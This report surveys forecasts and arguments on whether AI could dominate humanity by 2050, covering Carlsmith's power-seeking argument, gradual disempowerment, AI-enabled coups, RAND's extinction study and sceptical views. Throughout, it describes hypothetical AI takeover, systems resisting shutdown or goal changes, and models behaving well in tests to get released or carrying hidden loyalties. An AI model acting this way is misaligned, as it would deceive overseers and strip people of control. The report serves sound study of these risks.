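# Will advanced AI dominate humanity by 2050? Forecasts, scenarios and why experts disagree

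## What it would mean for AI to dominate humanity

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do with their own minds, such as writing, planning or programming. It has improved fast since the early 2020s. Researchers, governments and the companies that build it now argue over whether AI could replace people as the ones whose decisions mostly determine what happens in the world. Even people who know the technology well disagree. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales gives the example of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the field's top prizes. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the threat to humanity seriously, while Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous".

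This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "dominate" means. It could mean that machines have killed everyone, that a dictator rules with their help, or that they run the economy well and people benefit. Someone can think one of these likely and another close to impossible, so a probability means little unless it is clear which outcome it refers to. The date matters too, because many people who doubt that AI will dominate humanity by 2050 expect it to happen eventually.

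### A statement to put a date on

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe what happened. One survey question was in what year, if ever, each participant expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". A second sentence fixed how much power that meant: AI would have to hold at least as much over people as people held over other species in 2023. (The typical worried participant answered 2045 and the typical sceptic 2450.)

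The comparison with other species sets a high and slightly odd standard. Wolves live in Yellowstone today because people decided in the 1990s to bring them back. The wolves may be doing fine, but they had no say in the decision and would have had none if it had gone the other way. So the statement could be true even if billions of people lived comfortably.

Rosenberg and colleagues note that not every participant would have seen this outcome as bad. Some sceptics expected people and AI to merge gradually, or AI to share human values. An online essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, goes further and argues that because people are often selfish and incompetent, handing decisions to AI with good aims could increase people's effective control over events, and refusing to do so might be a grave mistake. Bales mostly sets aside whether losing control would be good or bad, but observes that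 a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it.

The statement is a weak forecasting target because no statistic would settle whether it had come true. Two forecasters could picture the same 2050 and give different answers. For example, they might disagree about whether AI dominates humanity if people still sign every law but always follow AI advisers that serve them faithfully, or if people have slowly become part machine.

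Domination here means that AI systems, rather than people, determine most of what matters in the world, whether they took that power or people gave it to them. Bales calls roughly this "disenfranchisement". He keeps "domination" for illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise wouldn't, and uses "incapacitation" for the loss of people's ability to feed themselves, make friends and build a decent life. Disenfranchisement can happen without the other two, since a well-run AI civilisation might leave everyone free and prosperous in daily life but give humanity no influence over where civilisation goes.

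### Five outcomes that people confuse

1. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain dominant power against the will of the people meant to control them. Suppose the systems that run a country's power grid, banks and army stop obeying, lock out their operators and spread abroad. Nobody has to die for this to happen. One worried participant in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* tentatively put 10% on a takeover without extinction.
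2. In gradual disempowerment, nobody seizes anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe companies and states replacing people because machines do the work better, until people can no longer steer the result. In the milder version people stay rich while almost all economic activity comes to serve ends that no human chose. In the harsher one they cannot afford food or land.
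3. Power concentration through AI means that a small group gains decisive power by controlling AI systems. A president with an army and a civil service of obedient machines no longer needs the consent of soldiers or clerks. The machines do as they are told, and humans still rule, but very few of them.
4. An AI catastrophe, as forecasting tournaments commonly define it, kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Terrorists might use a model to engineer a virus that kills a billion people, after which the surviving governments shut the model down. AI would then have less power than before.
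5. Extinction means that everyone dies. If an AI-designed virus did this and the power stations then failed for lack of staff, the computers would stop as well, and nothing would be left to dominate anybody.

Takeover leads to domination if it reaches far enough, and so does gradual disempowerment if it doesn't stop halfway. Power concentration differs because people still make the decisions, though the rulers might later lose control of their machines. The terms used in this debate can be confusing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will overpower every rival, assuming the actor keeps its AI under control. Its "extinction doctrine" is the view that AI will escape control, and it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Its "replacement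 doctrine" is the view that AI will do much of the work now done by humans without overturning the political order.

The death tolls overlap only loosely with these outcomes. Extinction within five years would also be a catastrophe, but a slow extinction, caused by falling births over a century, might never cross the 10% threshold. Extinction would end human influence, as Bales notes, but AI wouldn't necessarily gain the influence people had lost. Extinction also requires more argument than the other outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live scattered across the planet in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

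"Existential catastrophe" is the most confusing term because researchers define it differently. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction and a collapse without recovery, which they defined as a world economy under $1 trillion a year, or a population under one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left eight billion people alive and well off would not have counted. Sienicki and Sienicki count such a takeover if humans lose their influence permanently, and so do Kulveit and colleagues. A forecaster could therefore consistently give a tiny probability of existential catastrophe on the narrow definition and a large probability of domination, and anyone who quotes the tiny number as a forecast of domination has misread it.

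"Loss of control" is a looser term still. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they depend on, even if no AI gains anything. Control also comes in degrees, and one group can lose it while another keeps it. Chin and colleagues add that loss of control in this sense has long been possible, which makes it much too weak a test for domination.

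### From capable systems to lasting power

AI will dominate humanity by 2050 only if sufficiently capable systems exist by then, they get or take real authority over decisions that matter, and people cannot take that authority back. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar path to permanent disempowerment, in which authority passes to AI, human agency erodes, and people lose any realistic way of restoring it. They insist that each step needs its own argument.

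Most published forecasts concern capability, and they use several different thresholds. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a standard target in surveys of AI researchers, is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition concerns feasibility, so HLMI could exist while most offices still employed people. The term has also been defined less strictly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces one common version to a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which a machine had only to match a typical human in most professions.

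Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Researchers answering one survey put it 69 years later than HLMI, although the two sound nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues say this is partly because full automation also requires economic deployment. But both survey questions were about feasibility, so their other explanation, that answers depend on how the question is framed, seems better.

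Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary a lot. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Others require that the system choose its own goals, or that it automate AI research. Prediction platforms need criteria that someone can check, which tends to make the target narrower and easier and probably makes their forecast dates earlier. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Some people reserve the word for a system that outdoes humanity combined.

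As of late 2026, AI is strong at long technical tasks but has not reached HLMI, which covers every job from surgery to plumbing. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. That result was ahead of an already exponential trend. AI also contributes to its own development. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had been "instrumental in creating itself".

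Even a correct forecast of AGI by 2035 would not settle who is in charge in 2050. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when organisations use it widely; and when it visibly changes economies or the balance between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. The same delay after AGI in 2035 would put the gains between 2055 and 2075.

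The delay may be shorter this time, because software spreads over the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable system might help arrange its own deployment. The steps are therefore not independent, since more capable systems would gain authority more easily and be harder to remove.

The 2023 study shows that people can agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about when it will hold power. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, but they differed by four centuries on when AI would displace humans as the primary force. The sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that machines would be slow to gain the physical abilities needed to control resources, and that societies might decide not to deploy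 such AI widely or find it too expensive. Some thought AI would remain a tool, like the internet.

Authority is harder to define than capability, because formal permission and actual practice can differ. A bank's loan officers may be allowed to overrule the software but never do it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss of control, competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems work around or oppose human oversight. Both can end in domination, but they require different evidence. For example, experiments on whether models resist shutdown provide little evidence about whether government officials will stop reading the reports they sign.

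Domination differs from ordinary delegation in that people cannot reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing over authority is not in itself domination, as long as people keep effective decision rights, have a replacement for the AI, and have institutions able to change the terms. A city that lets AI run its traffic can go back to timed lights within a week. A country whose last human grid engineers retired twenty years ago has the same legal right to switch off the AI running its grid, but is much less likely to survive the attempt.

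### How the numbers fit together

Forecasters can estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. Suppose, for illustration, that one forecaster gives an 80% chance that capable enough systems will exist by 2050, a 30% chance that those systems will then hold real authority by that date, and a 50% chance that people will be unable to take it back. That forecaster's probability of domination by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%. A second forecaster who agrees on the 80% but gives 5% and 20% for the other two steps gets 0.8%. Their estimates of domination differ by a factor of fifteen even though they agree about AI progress.

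The 30% and the 50% are conditional forecasts, which assume that something else happens first. A person's conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition, must average to their overall forecast. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone puts existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event by 2030 that would lower the figure to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the figure must rise to about 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 plus 0.8 × 29.7 comes to 25. The organisers asked participants to revise forecasts that could not fit together in this way, and discarded the six sets out of 647 that remained incoherent.

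Studies usually report the median, which has half the answers above it and half below. One extreme answer has little effect on the median, but the median doesn't show how widely the answers vary. For example, the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and their individual answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2%.

Nine of those eleven sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. Sarma and colleagues caution that this skill may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away.

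## The argument that AI systems could seize power

People decide what happens to chimpanzees, and the usual explanation is that people are more intelligent, not stronger. If people build machines much more intelligent than themselves, they might end up in the chimpanzees' position. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People can also shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

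The argument that AI systems could seize power has four steps. People build capable systems that plan towards goals, and some of those systems end up with goals that nobody intended. These systems then seek power, resources and survival, because those help with almost any goal, and people fail to stop them.

### From an unintended goal to a bid for power

Carlsmith's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy focuses on AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some kind of work that brings power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they model the world well enough to work out what they could achieve by gaining power over people. A "goal" here means whatever outcome a system's plans steer towards, so the argument doesn't require the system to have feelings.

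Companies have an obvious reason to build such systems, since software that can run a project for a month is worth more than software that answers questions. *The problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, equates solving problems over a long period with goal-oriented behaviour, so that nobody could have one without the other. Carlsmith is less sure, and gives a one-in-five chance that there will be no strong incentive to build such planners, perhaps because collections of specialised programs will do the work instead.

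Training could give AI systems goals that nobody intended. Developers reward behaviour they can measure, but they do not write a system's goals directly or fully understand the goals it ends up with. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.

Most unintended goals would cause problems but not threaten humanity. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI that runs an electricity grid sends power only to town A during certain storms, though its designers wanted town B to get some too. It would be more worrying if the AI broke into other computers to plan town A's supply better, or resisted engineers who tried to stop it from running the grid.

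Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, because those means help with nearly all goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, following Steve Omohundro, listed five of them in *Superintelligence* (2014): staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The grid system can't supply town A if engineers have switched it off or given it a different goal, so it would have a reason to prevent both even if it didn't hate anyone or value power for its own sake.

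A simple version of this behaviour appeared in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded one team of AI players for staying hidden and the other for finding them, but gave no reward for touching the blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and later to take the ramps before the seekers could use them. This is weak evidence about the real world, and Carlsmith notes that the designers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved mathematically that the best plan for most possible goals keeps more options open. But developers don't choose goals at random, and trained systems aren't ideal planners.

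One objection is that plenty of intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort would probably be wasted, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Laws, scruples and rivals of roughly equal ability hold people back, and a much more capable machine might have none of these constraints.

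Carlsmith takes more seriously the possibility that training might teach systems not to consider such plans at all. Developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice, which evolution never did to humans. But the system would then have to understand that power would help and consistently ignore that fact, which he calls "a delicate dance". He names instrumental convergence as one of the parts of his argument most likely to mislead. That seems right, because instrumental convergence is a prediction about how trained systems will behave, and only experience with such systems can test it.

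### Why people might fail to stop it

Carlsmith worries about useful AI systems, since no company would deliberately release one that was obviously useless or rebellious. He asks readers to imagine that scientists have bred chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and give them food in exchange for vaccine designs and military strategies. Even if the chimpanzees cooperate at first, someone who wants to end a pandemic or win an election will give them more influence, and anyone who refuses their help will lose to someone who accepts it. An AI system with long-term goals would also have reason to behave well in tests if doing so got it released, so good test results would be poor evidence about its goals.

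Early failures would give some warning. People could respond by recalling products, passing laws or signing treaties, as they cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have so far refrained from cloning humans. Carlsmith thinks such corrections could well be enough. But people might recognise the problem without solving it, and more capable systems would get caught less often whether or not their goals had improved. Some companies might also ignore the warnings. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since AI could cause damage sooner and more visibly, which would make it easier to act.

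### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, see much less chance of escape. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. MIRI adds that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, so uncertainty about its goals is no reason for optimism. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

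Reviewers have mostly objected that the book asserts what it needs to prove. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the intended goals, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that the weakest step is the one from superhuman intelligence to overwhelming power. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that are never fully explained. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the lack of evidence, but they aren't neutral, since their critics say that their work will destroy the world.

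The chess comparison shows that a spectator can be sure a program will win without being able to predict its moves, so asking exactly how an AI would beat humanity is a weaker objection than it sounds. But chess players start with equal pieces, and an AI in conflict with humanity might start far behind, since it could depend on people for electricity. The comparison assumes that intelligence would outweigh this disadvantage, which critics doubt.

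### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last two columns below were added for this report to illustrate how the overall probability changes for a more sceptical and a more worried forecaster.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Sceptical | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
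| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build capable, planning, strategically aware systems | 65% | 65% | 50% | 85% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 65% | 95% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that will, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 25% | 65% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 50% | 85% |
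| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 25% | 70% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 90% | 98% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | | **0.9%** | **30.6%** |

Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40% because a system only has to be safe in the situations it encounters, not in every imaginable one, and he expects ordinary testing to catch many problems. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from enough damage to end human power. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. But if people had let AI do $1 trillion of damage after years of warnings, they would already be handling the problem badly.

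The sceptical forecaster lowers each of the first five premises by 15 percentage points and the last by 5, which brings the total below 1%. Raising them by the same amounts gives about 18%, and a total above 30% requires increases of up to 30 points. No single number in either column looks unreasonable. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, about a year after publishing, he raised the total to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises.

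Reaching MIRI's 90% this way would require an average probability of more than 98% for each premise. MIRI's figure has no date and concerns extinction, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is far too large for different definitions alone to explain.

Carlsmith's result is not a forecast of domination by 2050 either. The 5.4% probability after five premises is more relevant than his final figure, because the sixth premise is about how bad the outcome would be. A 2050 deadline is earlier than his, which should lower the estimate, while progress in AI since 2021 should raise the probabilities of the first two premises. For someone who already treats those two as certain, the probabilities of the next three multiply to 10.4%. These figures don't cover gradual disempowerment or power concentration.

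### Problems with multiplying the steps

Multiplying probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier steps as given, which people find difficult to do. Suppose that unintended goals are equally likely to be hard or easy to prevent, and that two later steps each have an 80% chance if they are hard to prevent and a 10% chance if they are easy. Each step then has a 45% chance overall, and a forecaster who ignores the connection between them would multiply 45% by 45% and get about 20%. The right answer is 32.5%, because if the first step happens, unintended goals are probably hard to prevent, which makes the second step more likely. Carlsmith himself warns that readers may not fully imagine how the world would look once the earlier premises had come true.

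Each extra premise also tends to lower the final probability, because forecasters rarely like to say 99%. Someone who puts 90% on each of ten premises ends up with 35% for the conclusion, perhaps without meaning to call it unlikely.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Systems that don't fit Carlsmith's three properties might seek power too, or a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity and release it by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Soares objected more fundamentally that it may be more natural to think of many separate ways to fail than of one chain. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that Carlsmith should ask how the world might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid catastrophe. For example, safety might require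 that developers find a reliable method, that every careless competitor adopts it, and that it keeps working as systems improve. If each of these were independently 80% likely, the chance of safety would be only about 51%.

That calculation can mislead in the same way, because people might survive without meeting all three conditions. A method that fails on stronger systems could still give people enough time to ban them. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith also replied that not splitting a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it in terms of things going well. He admits that this doesn't prove much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

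The opposite worry is that a long and detailed argument can persuade people beyond its evidence. Readers accept each step because it sounds plausible, and by the end a story about 2070 seems much more solid than it is. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions usually turn out wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who were already concerned. He tried to allow for both problems in his numbers but couldn't say by how much.

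He defends using numbers by arguing that "significant risk" would be vaguer and no better supported, and that people who make decisions about the future are betting on it anyway. This is reasonable, but the breakdown is more useful than the total, because two people can use it to find that they agree about the technology but disagree about, say, whether governments would react to a trillion-dollar disaster. The 5% is one person's careful judgement from 2021, and he doubled it within about a year.

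### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Many sceptics accept that an AI might seek power but doubt that it could physically win. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated risks to humanity and gave their reasons. Hadshar, writing with the institute, collected the arguments about AI. One of the most common was that it would be extraordinarily difficult to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, which the tournament counted as extinction. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people belong to tribes that need nothing from the outside world. Another team pointed out that an AI would need chip supply chains, mines and robot factories, and that several nuclear-armed states would try to destroy them while it was still taking control.

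Forecasters on the other side answered that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, and that it would need to succeed only once. One team thought an AI could do major harm just by controlling logistics, given how Covid-19 disrupted supply chains.

RAND, an American research institute, examined the question in more detail in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tested it on nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change.

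The team found nuclear weapons the least promising method. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are so spread out that some would probably survive the blasts, the radiation and the nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had shut themselves off, which the team couldn't rule out.

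The climate result is more alarming. Ordinary carbon emissions wouldn't be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could. People produce more than that weight of plastic each year. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND team called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute to it.

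In all three cases an AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running without human maintainers. Running without maintainers is a serious obstacle for now, since a pandemic would kill them too, possibly before the AI had finished causing extinction.

RAND's study is good evidence that extinction by these methods would be difficult and wouldn't happen by accident. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the team considered only three methods, all of which people already understand. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, makes this criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It also argues that extinction is the wrong threshold, because anyone who wants power can usually get it without killing everyone.

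### Why domination takes less

The Observatory's example is the Netherlands in 1940, which surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. The example is a little too simple, since Germany also had an army in the country to enforce the surrender, and an AI would need an equivalent. But it does show that a country can be conquered by killing a very small share of its people.

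Several of the arguments that Hadshar records against extinction are not arguments against domination. One team reasoned that an AI would leave remote villagers alone, as it would raccoons, because they would be no threat to it. The villagers would then be in the same position as Yellowstone's wolves. Another team expected that an AI that involved itself in human affairs would rather control people than destroy them, since people are useful, but controlling them would be domination.

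RAND's four requirements change similarly. An AI that wanted only to rule wouldn't need the aim of extinction, and it wouldn't need to survive without human maintainers, because it could pay, deceive or threaten living ones. Carlsmith notes that an AI's main route to power might be peaceful, such as selling goods and services that people want. Domination also wouldn't require a single machine to rule the world. Many systems could compete with one another while people had no say, just as chimpanzees have no power today even though no single government rules the world.

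Dominating humanity is harder than killing everyone in one respect, because an AI that spared people would have to stop billions of them from taking power back for as long as it ruled. It would need lasting control over weapons, communications and energy, or over the people who run them.

How hard it would be for an AI to seize power depends on how much of the world already runs on software. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on exercises about a "robot insurgency", in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. Participants prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis. RAND has separately warned that a single software update might one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. The objection that an AI couldn't act in the physical world is therefore strongest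 while machines still need people to dig, repair and deliver things, and it will be weaker in 2050 if robots do most of that work.

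## Gradual loss of human influence, and the case against it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies treat people well in large part because they need people to do most of their work. If AI did that work instead, people could lose their influence even if no AI system ever sought power.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep the economy, the state and culture roughly in line with what they want in two ways. People exert explicit influence when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence because a country stops working without their labour and cooperation, so even a dictator has to keep most of them fed and some of them loyal. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

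In the United States about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, a share that has stayed fairly steady for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere. People might live off shares instead, but owning things doesn't guarantee influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. (Many aristocrats stayed rich, so this is an example of the milder kind of disempowerment.)

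Wages may give little warning that people are losing influence. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

Culture depends on people to believe ideas and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers has tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy followers, or perhaps without any. A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and people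 did much of the copying, so it is only a limited example of what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

The economy as a whole could stop serving people even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

### A state that no longer needs its workers

A government that gets most of its revenue by taxing workers pays for schools and hospitals partly because educated, healthy people produce more, and it can't ignore a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of dependence on workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

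AI then takes over most of the country's office work. Income tax revenue shrinks, and taxes on the profits of a few AI companies replace it. The finance ministry now gains more from a new power station for data centres than from a new university, though nobody has decided to abandon the public. The government gives people who have lost their jobs a monthly payment. This solves the immediate economic problem but creates a political one, because citizens now depend for their income on a state they used to fund. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", meaning that people who have lost their economic power depend even more on the government continuing to act in their interests.

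The government also automates its police and army. Rulers know that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but drones might not refuse, and surveillance software could identify the organisers before a crowd formed. Elections continue, but ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and few citizens can follow the resulting laws. The AI companies, which are now the main taxpayers, lobby for looser rules and spend some of their profits persuading the public. A later government that wanted to put people back to work would lose revenue and fall behind countries that kept using AI instead.

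The best real-world evidence for this story comes from "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Their rulers don't need to tax most citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens take less part in politics. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is, although it also still needs its workers. Pensioners may be a better counterexample. Most no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them fairly generously, partly because they vote. So explicit control, such as voting, can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while they are a minority. Nobody knows whether it would still do so if almost everyone were in that position.

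Kulveit and colleagues don't say when this might happen or how likely it is, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The argument about institutions doesn't support such precise estimates. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption matters more for a slow process than for a sudden takeover, because a war, a financial crash or a change of policy has decades to interrupt it.

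Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene. Governments could tax AI revenue, require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI systems may own. But they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a rule when it costs them more profit.

### Rule by a few people

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how one person or a small group might use AI to seize power in a country, even an established democracy.

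The simplest way to seize power with AI is to replace people with machines that obey the leader. In one example, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Alternatively, the head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until an army bought robots that passed every security test and later carried out a coup. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack military robots. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of it.

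Unlike rule by AI, this would leave a human able to change course. If the dictator ordered free elections, the machines would hold them, whereas after an AI takeover nobody could expect the machines to obey such an order. Life might be equally bad for everyone else in both cases, but reliably obedient AI would make an AI takeover less likely while being more useful to a would-be dictator.

A coup carried out with AI could still end with AI in power. Forethought notes that plotters might unknowingly rely on misaligned systems, which would help with the coup and then take power. A reader commenting on Forethought's post *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters would make this easy, because they would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. Coup leaders might also instruct AI systems to pursue the leaders' goals indefinitely. If nobody could change those instructions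 after the leaders died, it would be hard to say that people still ruled.

All of this requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and the first two methods also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. Davidson and his co-authors think precautions could make the risk very low. For example, armies could buy AI from several suppliers, and independent auditors could search models for hidden loyalties. A powerful leader might remove some of these safeguards, but that would at least be visible.

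### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, with people in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their view that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that people can influence what happens at many steps in between.

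They divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model; companies turn it into a product, such as a coding assistant; early users learn what it is good for; and finally organisations, professions and laws change to make full use of it. In his July 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the last stage takes decades and had not really started even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. His example was electricity, which took a long time to make factories more productive. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else, which didn't work well. They then had to learn to send power wherever it was needed and rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, with new training, hiring practices and labour laws.

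Products can also fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so part of its apparent accuracy came from cases that doctors had already spotted.

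Narayanan's team has tried to measure this kind of problem. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing each task. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did. The team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

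Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI that designed a cure for cancer would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, and it couldn't shorten them by improving its own code. People also become more capable as their tools improve, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, a hostile AI would lack one of its main routes to power. They think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

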